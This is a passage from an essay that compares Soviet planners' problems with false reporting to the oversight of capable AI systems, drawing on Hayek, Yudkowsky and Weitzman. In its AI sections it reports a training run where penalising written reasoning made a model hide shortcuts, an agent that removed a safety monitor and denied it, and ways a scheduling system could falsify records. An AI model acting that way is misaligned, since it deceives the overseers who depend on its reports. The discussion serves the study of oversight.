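Here b is the bonus per ton and r is the rate at which the manager discounts future income. If b is 100 rubles, λ is one half and r is 10%, an extra ton is worth about 17 rubles to the manager, which is less than the 30 rubles of trouble. The extra ton raises next year's target by half a ton, the following year's by a quarter, and so on, so the lost bonuses eventually cancel most of the gain.

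A manager who expects to leave soon cares less about future targets. If r is 100%, the extra ton is worth 67 rubles, so the manager will make it. Planners could therefore weaken the ratchet effect by moving managers often, but a manager who is about to leave also has less reason to maintain the machines.

In the 1970s, Soviet planners tried a bonus formula that rewarded managers for proposing higher targets. Suppose the planner suggests 100 tons. The manager earns 70 rubles for each ton they add to the target, earns 50 for each ton produced above the new target, and loses 100 for each ton below it. A manager whose mill will make 110 tons earns 700 rubles by proposing 110, but 500 by proposing 100 and 400 by proposing 120. The manager therefore earns the most by proposing what the mill will actually make. But if the planner starts from 110 tons the next year, the manager again has a reason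 to hide what the mill can do.

A planner could promise not to use this information, but would be tempted to break the promise once the mill had shown how much it could make. *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1983) analyzes this problem for a planner who knows less about the firm's capacity than the firm does.

The ratchet effect may depend on having only one employer. In *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011) found substantial ratchet effects in an experiment when there was no competition in the labor market. Competition nearly eliminated them, whether conditions favored firms or workers. Soviet directors could change factories but not employers, because the state owned every factory.

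The size of the effect in ordinary companies is less certain. *The Ratchet Effect* (Matejka, Mahlendorf and Schäffer, 2020) showed that the tests in earlier studies can detect a ratchet effect where none exists.

### Interviews and archives

Much of the early evidence about Soviet managers came from former Soviet citizens stranded in Western Europe after the Second World War, including army deserters and people the Germans had used as forced labor. Berliner drew on interviews with them for *Factory and Manager in the USSR* (1957). They described directors who hoarded materials and workers, rushed to finish work at the end of each month, and sent agents to plead with suppliers. The Hungarian economist Kornai independently found similar behavior in his own country's light industry, so these habits did not depend on Stalin alone.

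As Harrison recounts, Berliner's informants said that managers rarely dared to invent figures. More often they "borrowed" output from the next month and counted it toward the current one. In later interviews, emigrants similarly described deceptions that were common but small. However, most of these emigrants had held junior posts and often knew about false reports only secondhand.

Harrison compared this account with Soviet records. The government issued a secret decree against false reporting in July 1946, and 160 trials followed between October 1946 and June 1947. Party investigators also confirmed 88 cases between 1943 and 1962. Where the files gave the size of the fraud, it averaged 25% of the plan in the trials and 22% in the party cases.

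These frauds were much larger than those the emigrants described, but the files contain only detected cases, and officials may have recorded mainly the most serious ones. Harrison infers that there were at least a hundred times as many minor frauds as the files show. The estimate is rough because it relies partly on surveys of scientists, in which 2% admitted fabricating data and 34% admitted lesser misconduct.

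The cases show how managers deceived the planners:

- In August 1943, a tank factory in Cheliabinsk reported that it had met its monthly target, but finished the work on September 15. It did the same thing the next month, and won third prize in a national competition.
- At the end of 1960, officials in the same city accepted 36 apartment blocks as finished although they lacked floors, plastering, water or heating. Some had no roofs.
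- In late 1960, Ukrainian farms "sold" the state 2,000 tons of potatoes but kept them in storage. By spring the potatoes were gone, so the farms bought them back on paper, at about twice the price. The farms and the state buyer both met their targets, while the people who needed the potatoes went without.

The buyer had little reason to complain about receiving no potatoes, because the buyer also had a target and a false receipt helped to meet it. Harrison found that collusion was normal, with an average of five offenders in each party investigation and as many as 76 in one.

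The party was supposed to check such reports. Padgett explains that it had its own hierarchy alongside the economic one, partly to make lying harder. But provincial party leaders were responsible for the output of local factories, so a report of low output hurt them too. When the tank factory fell behind, the provincial party secretary did not expose the shortfall and told the director to catch up by October 5. An independent line of reporting is of little use if the people in it are judged by the same figures.

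The largest public scandal came in Riazan, a rural province near Moscow. In 1958 Nikita Khrushchev, Stalin's successor, began a campaign to match American meat consumption, which required raising deliveries from 8 million tons to more than 20 million within a few years. Riazan's party leader, Aleksei Larionov, made ambitious promises. To meet them, the province slaughtered livestock on a huge scale and counted some deliveries more than once. Other provinces made similar promises, so they could not all cover their shortfalls by buying from their neighbors. The scheme collapsed, and Larionov shot himself.

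The government itself worked from the figures it published. Berliner describes how German troops captured a copy of the secret economic plan for 1941, whose statistics were virtually identical to those the planning chairman had announced in public. This reassured Western scholars who used Soviet data, but it did not show that the factories had reported accurately.

### When the state always pays

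A manager might still avoid waste if losses could close the factory. Kornai argued that this threat was weak in socialist economies, because the state usually covered an enterprise's losses with subsidies, tax relief or easy credit. He called this a soft budget constraint. A firm with a soft budget constraint may do better by lobbying the ministry than by cutting its costs or finding more customers.

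The state may rescue a bad project even if it would have preferred never to start it. Suppose a ministry spends 10 million rubles on a factory, then learns that finishing it will cost another 6 million and that it will be worth only 8 million. The whole project loses 8 million, but the first 10 million is gone either way, so finishing the factory now gains 2 million. If the director foresees this, the ministry's warning that it will pay no more has little effect. A private bank can face the same temptation, but many small lenders may find it harder to agree on a rescue.

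The farms of Riazan had very soft budgets for a while. Harrison quotes the historian Oleg Khlevniuk, who found that in October 1960 the province's collective farms had 2.6 million rubles in the bank and owed 350.2 million. But the rescue did not reach everybody, and many farms could not pay their peasants, who stopped coming to work.

### The giant nail

In 1959, Khrushchev complained that Soviet factories made chandeliers as heavy as possible because their targets were in tons. The best-known story about Soviet planning, in which a nail factory with a target in tons makes one enormous nail, comes from a cartoon in the satirical magazine *Krokodil*, not from any known factory.

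Berliner gives a better-documented example. Spending on housing fell one year, but the amount of new housing appeared to rise. A Western researcher noticed that officials had switched from counting "dwelling floor space" to "total floor space", which included hallways and stairwells and was usually about 30% larger. Once she knew this, she could correct the figures.

The joke is misleading because the nail factory really makes what it reports, whereas in most of the cases Harrison describes, the goods were late, unfinished, of poor quality or missing. Planners could have prevented giant nails by specifying sizes, but a more detailed target would not have ensured that the apartments in Cheliabinsk had roofs. That required an inspection by someone with no stake in the target.

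### Two computer networks

Some planners hoped computers would help. In 1962 Viktor Glushkov, who led a cybernetics institute in Kyiv, proposed a national network, later called OGAS, to carry economic data between enterprises, regional centers and Moscow. The finance ministry opposed it, and rival agencies fought over who would control it. In 1970 the Politburo, the party's top committee, rejected the full plan, and ministries then built separate systems that often could not exchange data.

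Politics, not bad data, stopped the network before anyone could learn whether Soviet computers, which were scarce and often incompatible, were powerful enough. A working network would still have depended on what managers reported. It could have compared a seller's reports with a buyer's more quickly, but it would have found no mismatch in the potato fraud, because the farms and the state buyer had already made their records agree.

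Chile's project, Cybersyn, was smaller. In 1971 Salvador Allende's socialist government invited the British management consultant Stafford Beer to design a system for the industries it was taking over. Factories sent a few daily figures by telex to a computer in Santiago, which checked them for unusual changes. The designers wanted factories to handle most problems themselves and to alert higher officials only about those they failed to fix. During a truck owners' strike in October 1972, the government used the telex network to find working trucks and direct supplies.

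Chile's Project Cybersyn needed little computing power because it did not try to calculate a plan for the economy. Its use during the 1972 truckers' strike is evidence that fast communication helps in an emergency, even without much computing. Some of its data arrived late. A military coup ended the project in September 1973, too soon to show whether managers would have learned to manipulate the figures.

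### What Soviet planning did well

Soviet planning could still achieve goals that were narrow and easy to measure. Padgett calls Stalin's economic changes "an astonishing success" judged by the war against Hitler, but admits that this is contestable and condemns the mass murder that accompanied them. In 1942, after losing much of its industrial territory, the Soviet Union made about 24,000 tanks and self-propelled guns, roughly four times as many as Germany.

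Even the false reports from Cheliabinsk concerned real tanks that came out about two weeks late. Tanks are easy to count, and the army had a strong reason to reject bad ones. The government could also give tank factories first claim on steel and labor and accept shortages elsewhere. Tank production was closer to what Hayek called an engineering problem, with one main goal, than to the task of balancing millions of wants.

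But the defense industry's success at producing weapons did not mean it produced them cheaply. Berliner reports Harrison's finding that contractors hid their costs, withheld information from the military and raised prices when they could. The planners could count the tanks they received, but they couldn't tell how many more the same resources could have produced.

### A penalty on an AI model's reasoning

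An AI developer faces a related problem when it trains a model with rewards. The model may find a shortcut, a way to score well without doing the task as intended. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a developer can read it to look for shortcuts.

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally also covered the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

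Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives more details. The training run was small and did not contribute to any production model. The 61% refers to how often words related to shortcuts appeared, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. If those signs track the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end. The number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned fell only from about 89 to 80. Anyone who judged the model by how often it used those words would have thought it had improved a great deal.

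In a comparable run without visible reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty made the model mention shortcuts less, but it does not show that the penalty caused the 26% rise in shortcuts, which might have happened anyway.

As in Soviet planning, the penalty fell partly on admitting a problem. A director who reported a shortfall lost a bonus, just as the model lost reward when its reasoning mentioned a shortcut. The director's reports and the model's reasoning both became less useful to the people who relied on them.

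Soviet managers, however, knew they were lying and recruited others to help, whereas the model may not have intended to hide anything. Training favors whatever scores better, and reasoning that left out the shortcut scored better. There is also no evidence of a ratchet effect, in which the model would have held back to avoid harder tasks later. Google could examine the solutions and compare two training runs, while Gosplan could not run the same factory twice under different rules.

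Google cites the result as a reason not to penalize what its models write in their reasoning, though it can still penalize a shortcut it finds in the solution. Soviet planners could likewise have stopped punishing directors who admitted a shortfall. But directors would have had less reason to avoid shortfalls unless planners had another way to tell bad luck from bad management.

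## Can an overseer predict what a more capable optimizer will do?

Soviet planners could expect factory directors to understate what their plants could make, but could not tell what any one director was hiding. Overseers of AI systems may likewise be able to predict some general features of what a system will do, but not the details. Hayek and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky each tried to explain what people can know about something they cannot follow step by step. They argued independently and on different grounds, so an overseer who borrows either argument has to check that its grounds apply to the system being overseen.

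### Deep Blue's moves and Deep Blue's result

In 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Its programmers could not have beaten Kasparov themselves, so they could not have predicted its moves. If they had, they could have beaten him by playing those moves. *Vinge's Principle*, a page on Arbital, where Yudkowsky published much of his work, states the general rule that in any domain too complicated for perfect play, less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones. The principle is named after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. When he tried to sell a story about a human with amplified intelligence, the editor John Campbell replied that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write it.

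The condition about perfect play matters because people can learn to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so a perfect player won't surprise them. The principle also rules out predicting every move, but not predicting some of them. An amateur can often guess that a grandmaster will recapture a piece, and the grandmaster's advantage lies in the moves the amateur would not have guessed. Surprising moves don't prove skill, though. *Cognitive uncontainability* (Yudkowsky, 2015) points out that an AI system may be unpredictable because it searches among options that people find hard to think about, while still being less capable than a person overall.

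A reader of Arbital's page objected that a person could predict Deep Blue's moves exactly by working through its program with pencil and paper. This is true in theory, but Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second. At one position a second, a person would need more than a thousand years to reproduce three minutes of its search. Anyone who finished would also be playing as well as Deep Blue, only more slowly, which is consistent with the principle. An overseer could get the same kind of prediction quickly by running a second copy of an AI system, as long as the overseer knew what inputs the first copy would receive.

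Chess players predict results with much less work. The Elo rating system, which ranks players by their past results, gives:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Here d is a player's rating advantage, and a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. The expected score is 1 ÷ 1.1, or about 0.91, with an advantage of 400 points, and 1 ÷ 1.01, or about 0.99, with 800. The formula's only input is d, so someone who barely knows the rules of chess can use it.

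Yudkowsky calls this state of knowledge Vingean uncertainty. As a player gets stronger, a weaker observer becomes less able to predict the next move and more confident about how the game will end. But even an expected score of 0.99 allows one loss or two draws in every hundred games, and a similar failure rate would be poor in surgery.

A thought experiment shows that knowing the odds of each move is different from knowing the likely result of the game. Suppose an observer assigns probabilities to Deep Blue's possible moves at every turn, and these probabilities are accurate on average. For example, the observer gives a 5% chance to moves that seem to throw away a piece, and Deep Blue makes such a move on 5% of its turns. A second player, RandomBlue, picks each move at random according to the observer's probabilities. In any position, the observer therefore assigns the same probabilities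 to both players' moves.

Over 40 turns, each player will seem to throw away a piece about twice. The observer should suspect a trap when Deep Blue does it, because Deep Blue ranked that move above all the others, whereas RandomBlue's lottery has probably just landed on a bad move. RandomBlue has an 87% chance of making at least one such move, and a strong opponent will beat it easily. The observer could work out which sacrifices were sound given unlimited time to calculate, but otherwise has to rely on knowing that Deep Blue is trying to win and is good at it.

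A reader's comment on *Belief in Intelligence*, another of Yudkowsky's essays, contrasts Kasparov with a pinball machine. We can predict that a pinball will end up at the bottom without predicting any of its bounces, just as we can predict that Kasparov will win without predicting his moves. But the odds of each bounce are enough to prove that the ball will reach the bottom, whereas the odds of each of Kasparov's moves are not enough to prove that he will win.

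*Belief in Intelligence*, an essay by Yudkowsky on the website Read the Sequences, gives an everyday case. A friend drives you to the airport through a city you don't know. You can't predict a single turn, yet you are confident that you will arrive, and you would be just as confident if the friend lived in another neighborhood. Yudkowsky writes that this confidence requires the friend to want you to catch the flight, be able to plan a route and know the city. The first condition concerns the friend's goal, and the other two concern ability.

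### Efficiency relative to an observer

How much better does an optimizer have to be before an overseer should stop second-guessing it? Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* answers with two definitions, both of which apply within a particular domain:

- An agent is epistemically efficient relative to you if you cannot predict which way its estimates will be wrong.
- An agent is instrumentally efficient relative to you if its strategy does at least as well, by its own standards, as the best one you can think of.

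Neither definition requires perfection. A superintelligence may not know how many hydrogen atoms are in a star. But if you have a reason to think it will guess 10% too high, it can find the same reason and correct the guess. In symbols, if T is the true number and A is the agent's estimate, then your expectation of T − A, given everything you know, is zero. If you learn the agent's estimate, it becomes your best estimate too.

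An overseer can test whether an AI system is efficient relative to the overseer by looking for predictable errors in the system's estimates. If a hospital notices that knee replacements regularly take 12 minutes longer than its AI system estimates, it can predict the next error, so the system is not efficient relative to the hospital. But the test covers only the estimates the system reports, and an efficient system with a reason to mislead the hospital could hold one estimate and report another.

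Asset prices are the main precedent for epistemic efficiency. If many people could tell that a $100 share would cost $110 next month, they would buy it now and push the price up until the expected gain was gone. *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, part of an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggests that "inexploitable prices" would have been a better name than "efficient markets". A price may turn out to be badly wrong, but most people cannot say in advance whether it is too high or too low.

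The word "relative" makes this easier to reconcile with Grossman and Stiglitz, who showed that prices cannot reveal all information when research is costly. A market can be efficient relative to someone who only reads the newspaper but not relative to a trader who has paid for research. *If Anyone Builds It* likewise mentions friends of its authors who made money by predicting how the COVID lockdowns would affect share prices.

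Instrumental efficiency helps an overseer rule out some predictions about what a system will do. Yudkowsky often uses the example of an AI system whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Suppose somebody argues that it will follow a plan that yields a million paperclips, and you can think of another that yields two million. If the system is efficient relative to you, it will not follow the first plan unless you have underestimated that plan or overestimated yours. You can expect it to make at least as many paperclips as your plan would, but you can't conclude that it will follow your plan, because it may find a better one.

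An optimizer can outperform its overseer and still make mistakes that the overseer correctly recognizes. If Anyone Builds It notes that a moderately stronger chess player will usually beat you but will also make some blunders that you correctly identify. You should doubt your judgment of an apparent blunder only when the player is much stronger than you. For most overseers, the gap in skill will probably be somewhere between these two. One reader of Arbital's page thought that when a Google Maps suggestion seems stupid, there is about a 40% chance that it really is.

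### Why a company can be less efficient than its share price

Yudkowsky says the comparison with markets fails for instrumental efficiency, because market prices do not choose among strategies. Arbital gives the example that nobody knows how to spend $100 million on an asset market and get back a design for a nuclear power plant so good that no person could propose a better one.

According to the same page, corporations are not superintelligences. When a company fires its chief executive or abandons a mistake that many traders had recognized for years, its share price often rises immediately. Traders who spot a mistake in the share price can profit by trading on it, which corrects the price, but they have no comparable way to profit from correcting the company's strategy. The price can therefore be efficient relative to nearly everyone while the company's decisions are not.

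Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* adds that an organization's advantage depends on how well people can divide up the work. Boeing can design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could. But if a company the size of Microsoft had entered a Go tournament in 2010, it would have played about as well as its best player. Kasparov also won a chess game against a team drawn from the whole world. Companies also do not pursue a single goal consistently. For example, an executive may pass up a profit for fear of personal legal trouble.

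For these reasons, Yudkowsky thinks people can often predict what a company will do, and sometimes see a better strategy than the one it is following. Experience overseeing companies may therefore make overseeing AI look easier than it is.

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, objected in the discussion below Arbital's page on efficiency. He read epistemic efficiency as roughly "smarter in every way", whereas most arguments about AI concern systems that are smarter in some ways. He did not think the safety problem changed in kind once a system became efficient, because a less efficient system might still do nearly all the things people worry about an efficient one doing. He also thought people reason better about AI when they picture an idealized corporation rather than an idealized human, and that many ways of aligning an AI system with human values would also work on organizations.

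A reply on the page granted that people often assume efficiency when a much weaker assumption would support their conclusion, but it defended the idea as a quick answer to anyone who expects a very capable AI system to make a mistake that a person could spot.

Christiano's point is more useful to an overseer today. A system that is better than its overseer at most things may still make errors the overseer can predict, and the overseer should look for those errors before assuming there are none. Yudkowsky's definition is still useful as a warning, because a safety plan that depends on the system overlooking something obvious will fail once the system becomes efficient relative to the people who wrote it.

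### Hayek's pattern predictions

In his Nobel lecture, *The Pretence of Knowledge* (1974), Hayek defined pattern predictions as predictions of a structure's general attributes, without specific statements about its parts. For example, economists know under what conditions supply will equal demand, but not at which prices. Hayek thought they would never know the prices, because these depend on knowledge dispersed among everyone in the market.

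Statistics can sometimes replace missing details. A physicist does not need to track every molecule in a gas, because the average is enough. Hayek said this does not work in an economy, where the result depends on how the parts are connected. For example, no one could have worked out from the average price of metals which users of tin could switch to glass.

Hayek compared an economist to a spectator at a ball game between players of about equal skill. The spectator soon learns which game it is and what kinds of actions to expect, but cannot predict the result without knowing the state of each player's attention, heart and muscles. This is compatible with Yudkowsky's claim about chess, although it looks like the reverse, because Hayek's players are evenly matched. The Elo formula gives such players an expected score of one half, and the result becomes predictable only when one side is much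 stronger.

The textbook example of a pattern prediction is a binding price ceiling, a legal maximum below the price at which the market would settle. In the steel market described earlier, demand is 100 − 2p tons and supply is 4p − 20 tons, so the market settles at $20. If the government sets a ceiling of $15, buyers want 70 tons and producers offer 40, leaving a shortage of 30 tons. If demand were instead 80 − p and supply 3p, the market would still settle at $20, but the shortage at $15 would be 20 tons. An economist who knows neither pair of formulas can still predict a shortage, because buyers want more at a lower price and producers offer less.

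The economist does need to know that producers compete. Suppose one company makes all the steel, at a cost of $10 a ton, and faces the first of those demand formulas. It earns the most by charging $30 and selling 40 tons. If the government caps the price at $20, the company still earns $10 on every ton, so it sells all 60 tons that people want, and there is no shortage even though the cap is below the old price.

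Hayek insisted that pattern predictions can be proved false. He said his own theory of unemployment would fail if wages rose generally while the money supply stayed constant, and unemployment did not follow. To test the prediction about the price ceiling, we have to agree beforehand that the ceiling is binding and that producers compete. Otherwise a defender can explain away any failure by saying one of these conditions did not hold.

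*Lesser Degrees of Explanation*, a paper on Hayek's methodology, adds that a theory may leave out too much to give a full explanation even with all the data. The steel formulas, for example, do not cover whether buyers will queue, bribe the producers or accept worse steel, so we could not use them to predict these responses however precisely we measured demand and supply.

Hayek also valued predictions of what will not happen. In a 1955 essay quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day 2174* (2017), he pointed out that it may be extremely useful to know there will be no water on a journey. Lovasz (2023), in *F. A. Hayek, Complexity Pioneer*, reads him as allowing only negative predictions about complex systems, but Hayek called the distinction between positive and negative predictions one of degree. Forecasting a shortage, for example, means predicting both that some buyers will go without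 and that the shops will not be full.

### Must a mind be more complex than what it explains?

Hayek made a stronger claim about the limits of understanding in *The Sensory Order* (1952), a psychology book which argues that the mind works by classifying things. He says that any apparatus that classifies objects must be more complex than the objects. It would follow that no mind can fully explain another mind as complex as itself, let alone a more complex one. If this also ruled out prediction, nobody could oversee a more complex AI system by anticipating what it would do.

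Hayek's proof relies on counting the kinds of object that an apparatus must tell apart. Suppose we describe objects by three yes-or-no properties, such as whether they are heavy, red or round. Three properties give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 kinds of object, and the apparatus must respond differently to each. Twenty properties give more than a million kinds. Hayek's simplest example is a machine that sorts objects by length. Each object has only one length, but the machine must be able to respond to many.

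In his proof, Hayek measures an object's complexity by its number of properties, but the apparatus's complexity by the number of kinds it can tell apart. An apparatus with 20 switches has more than a million possible settings, so it can record each of a million kinds of object with a different setting. If we count parts in both cases, the apparatus need not be much more complex than the objects it sorts.

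Computers provide another counterexample. One computer can exactly simulate another of the same design if it has enough time and spare memory. But a computer with no spare memory cannot hold a complete copy of itself and also do something else. Similarly, an overseer with less memory than an AI system cannot hold a full model of it, which is a good reason to doubt that people could ever follow everything a large system does.

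However, the limit applies to full explanation, and most predictions require far less. Hayek himself defines an object's complexity by only the properties we use to classify it. If we only want to know whether steel will be in short supply, we can sort the whole steel industry into one of two classes with a rule that compares two prices.

*Hayek's Theory on Complexity and Knowledge* (Fiori, 2009) criticizes Hayek for usually measuring complexity by the number of variables, since even very elementary structures can contain a great many. Which variables matter depends on the level at which we study the system. A liter of air contains more than 10^22 molecules, yet a simple formula predicts its pressure from its temperature.

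Hayek distinguished full explanation from "explanation of the principle". We may understand perfectly how waves form and still never predict the shape of a particular wave. He also allowed that people could build a machine that predicts what a brain will do, although no brain could do so unaided. He compared such a machine to a calculating machine, whose results we cannot know beforehand except that they will "satisfy certain conditions". Yudkowsky later made a similar point about Deep Blue, whose programmers knew that its moves would tend to win but not what those moves would be.

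### What is it trying to do?

The two kinds of prediction require different knowledge. Read the Sequences states that we can predict Kasparov's result because we know his goal. The buyers and sellers in a market pursue their own aims rather than a single goal, and Lovasz notes that Hayek rejected the idea that a spontaneous order has a purpose. We can predict the shortage of steel, even if nobody intends it, because we know roughly how buyers and sellers respond to prices.

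Some systems behave as if they had a goal because they correct their own errors, a process called negative feedback. *The Road to Servomechanisms* (Oliva, 2015) traces how Hayek took this idea from engineers and scientists who studied control systems. An animal that gets too hot sweats until its temperature falls. Without a price ceiling, a shortage of steel raises the price until the shortage disappears. An observer who knows about the feedback can predict that the temperature will fall or the shortage will end, but cannot infer that the animal will stay healthy or that the steel will go to good uses.

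An overseer may be unsure of an AI system's goal. Suppose you are 90% sure that a chess program is trying to win and 10% sure that it is trying to lose. If it has an 800-point rating advantage, it will score about 0.99 in the first case and close to zero in the second, so your expected score for it is 0.9 × 0.99, or about 0.89. Making the program far stronger cannot raise this above 0.9. Greater ability makes a forecast more reliable only if the forecaster is right about the goal, and it makes a mistake about the goal more damaging.

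A thousand wins would show that a game-playing program was not trying to lose, but an overseer cannot use good results to distinguish between goals that have so far led to the same behavior. A hospital's AI system might aim to shorten patients' waits or only the waits that appear in its records. If the records have been accurate until now, either goal would explain the results the hospital has seen. The hospital can be confident that recorded waits will keep falling, because the system would reduce them under either goal, but it should be less confident about how long patients will actually wait.

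An overseer may be able to predict some of what an AI system will do without knowing its goal, because agents with very different goals often find the same things useful, such as energy, money or staying in operation. Writers on AI call this instrumental convergence. If we found an alien machine that collected energy and distributed it efficiently, we could tell that somebody had designed it well without knowing what it was for. So an overseer could watch for an AI system acquiring resources it does not need for its task. But such predictions apply best to an agent that pursues its goals consistently. Arbital observes that companies only sometimes act as if they wanted to survive, and an AI system might be equally inconsistent.

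### Forecasting a surgery schedule

Suppose a hospital is about to let a more capable AI system schedule its surgeries. The hospital cannot predict which patient will be in which operating room on Tuesday, and it would have little use for the system if it could. But if the system is trying to minimize overtime and is efficient relative to the staff, the hospital can predict that the schedule will need no more overtime, on average, than the best one the staff could draft. This prediction fails if the system has a different goal or is less capable than the hospital thinks.

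The hospital can make another forecast without knowing the system's goal or how capable it is. Suppose 12 patients a day need a recovery bed after surgery, but only 10 beds become free each day. The backlog will grow by two patients a day no matter how the system schedules the operations. Like the forecast of a steel shortage, this one comes from a simple model. It leaves out nearly everything about how the hospital works.

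The forecast could still fail if the system changed something the model holds fixed. It might send patients home a day early, which would free more beds and could be a good idea or a dangerous one. Yudkowsky notes that a novice can be sure a chess program will not reach out and upset the board, but that every computer is part of a much more complicated world. Somebody from the eleventh century would not recognize a sketch of an air conditioner as a way to cool a house, because they would not know the physics behind it. Similarly, the hospital can rule out early discharges by denying the system control over them, but it can do this only for options that somebody on its staff has thought of.

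## Can an overseer steer an optimizer it cannot predict?

Governments influence markets they cannot forecast. When a central bank raises its short-term interest rate, it expects people to borrow and spend less, but it doesn't know which companies will postpone a new factory or which families will decide against a bigger house. Brunnermeier explains that much of the effect comes through traders. The bank announces how it will adjust its rate as conditions change, and traders combine this with what they know when they set the long-term rates that companies and home buyers pay. Sometimes the bank doesn't have to move its own rate at first, because traders have already acted on the change they expect. Mervyn King, then governor of the Bank of England, compared this to a goal by Diego Maradona, who ran almost straight while the defenders moved to where they thought he would turn.

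To steer this way, the bank needs to predict a pattern of behavior, but not what anyone in particular will do. It also needs an instrument that still works reasonably well when its estimates are wrong.

### Prices and quantities

A planner who wants a factory to do more of something can either order a quantity or offer a price and let the factory choose the quantity. In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), Weitzman pointed out that a planner with complete information could get the same result either way. The choice matters only when the planner is unsure of something, such as the factory's costs.

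Suppose a government wants a factory to filter soot from its smoke. At 10 tons a day, the government expects filtering one more ton to cost $20. The cleaner air from that ton is also worth $20, so 10 tons looks best. Each further ton costs $1 more to filter than the last. But the government's cost estimate is off by $2 a ton, and is equally likely to be too high or too low.

If the government orders 10 tons, it gets 10 tons. If it offers $20 a ton instead, the factory filters 8 tons when costs are high and 12 when they are low. When costs are high, the factory avoids spending $42 on the last two tons, but people lose the cleaner air:

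| Fall in the value of each further ton | Value of the two missing tons | Cost of filtering them | Better instrument |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | $41 | $42 | Price, by $1 |
| $3 | $46 | $42 | Order, by $4 |

When costs are low, the factory filters two extra tons, and the differences are the same. Weitzman's formula gives the expected advantage of the price over the order:

Δ = σ²(B″ + C″) ÷ (2C″²)

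Here σ² is the variance of the government's error about the cost of another ton, which is 4 for an error of $2 either way. C″ is how fast that cost rises with each ton, here 1. B″ is how fast the value of another ton changes with each ton, here −0.5 or −3. The formula gives +1 in the first case and −4 in the second. The price is better if the cost of another ton rises faster than its value falls, and the order is better if the cost rises more slowly. Greater uncertainty about costs increases the advantage of the better instrument but does not change which one is better. Weitzman later showed in *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions* (2019) that the same test can work for several governments whose pollution affects each other.

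When value falls steeply, even a small shortfall causes a large loss. Weitzman's example is an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of flights. If the government offered a price for flights, too few planes might come, and people would die. Ordering each airline to supply a fixed share avoids that risk, but it wastes money because some airlines could fly more cheaply than others.

Weitzman thought prices could go disastrously wrong in more situations than orders could. For example, if each extra unit costs little more to produce than the last, a slightly wrong price leads to far too much or too little output. The case for an order is also stronger when the planner is unsure how strongly producers will respond to a price. In the soot example, the price's $1 advantage disappears if the standard deviation of the factory's response equals the average response. Prices do better when there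 are many producers with unrelated costs, because the producers who can do the work cheaply do most of it.

A hospital could apply the same test to an AI system that schedules its surgeries. The 101st hour of overtime is hardly worse than the 100th, so a penalty for each hour makes sense. Operating without an anesthetist could kill someone, so the hospital should forbid it rather than set a penalty for it. However, Weitzman was writing about producers who follow orders and whose output a planner can measure. A system that falsified the schedule could escape both the penalty and the ban.

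### General rules and commands

With either instrument, the planner has already decided how much of a particular thing it wants. Hayek thought governments should make few such decisions and rely on general rules instead. In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), he compared general rules to putting up signposts, and specific decisions to ordering people to take a certain road.

Someone can write a general rule, such as a ban on dumping waste in rivers, without knowing the circumstances of each person who will follow it, as they would need to when giving a command. The rule applies to everybody, and people can use their own knowledge to decide what to do within it. In his Nobel lecture, Hayek urged governments to act like gardeners, who provide good conditions for growth, rather than like craftsmen, who shape every detail.

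General rules sometimes give bad results in particular cases. Hayek accepted this because people could plan around rules they knew in advance. He also admitted that a law becomes more like a command as it gets more specific, so there is no sharp line between the two.

### OpenAI's Model Spec

AI developers also have to decide how much to specify. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganized the document around five values. Its models should be faithful to what people intend, keep harm to a minimum, be honest and transparent, respect people's agency, and show "care". OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* attributes the change to models' need for "good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address".

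Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. OpenAI also retired most of its detailed guidance on style. According to Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026), most rules are defaults that users and developers can change, with firm limits only where people need protection.

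The change may be smaller than it sounds. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the new text with the old and finds them similar in philosophy and practice. The strictest principles are the same, and Mowshowitz still reads the document as a set of rules for action. He also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give a model little help with hard cases.

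Like Hayek, OpenAI reasons that whoever writes the rules cannot foresee every situation, so it makes sense to leave some decisions to whoever is there. But Hayek wanted people to be free to pursue their own aims, whereas OpenAI wants its models to pursue other people's. Its rules are therefore more like an employer's instructions to an assistant than laws for citizens. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, the model may point out that a user could regret sending an angry email, but should not treat its guess about the user's later wishes as a decision the user has made. The model should also support human attempts to correct it or shut it down.

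Hayek would also have been uneasy about the wording. He complained that terms like "fair" and "reasonable" in laws gave officials so much discretion that nobody could predict their decisions. The word "care" allows at least as much discretion, and here it is the model that exercises it.

Finally, citizens know that courts can punish them for breaking a rule, while OpenAI relies largely on training to make its models follow the Spec. OpenAI tested earlier models and measured overall compliance of 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. It says its models do not yet fully reflect the updated Spec. Constantin notes that a week before the update, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

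### Are more capable agents harder to direct?

Giving a model more room for judgment is riskier if models become harder to direct as they become more capable. Economists study a similar question in principal–agent theory. A principal, such as a farm owner, hires an agent, such as a manager, who knows or does things the owner cannot see. The owner may have to pay the manager more than the minimum the manager would accept, and economists call the difference an agency rent.

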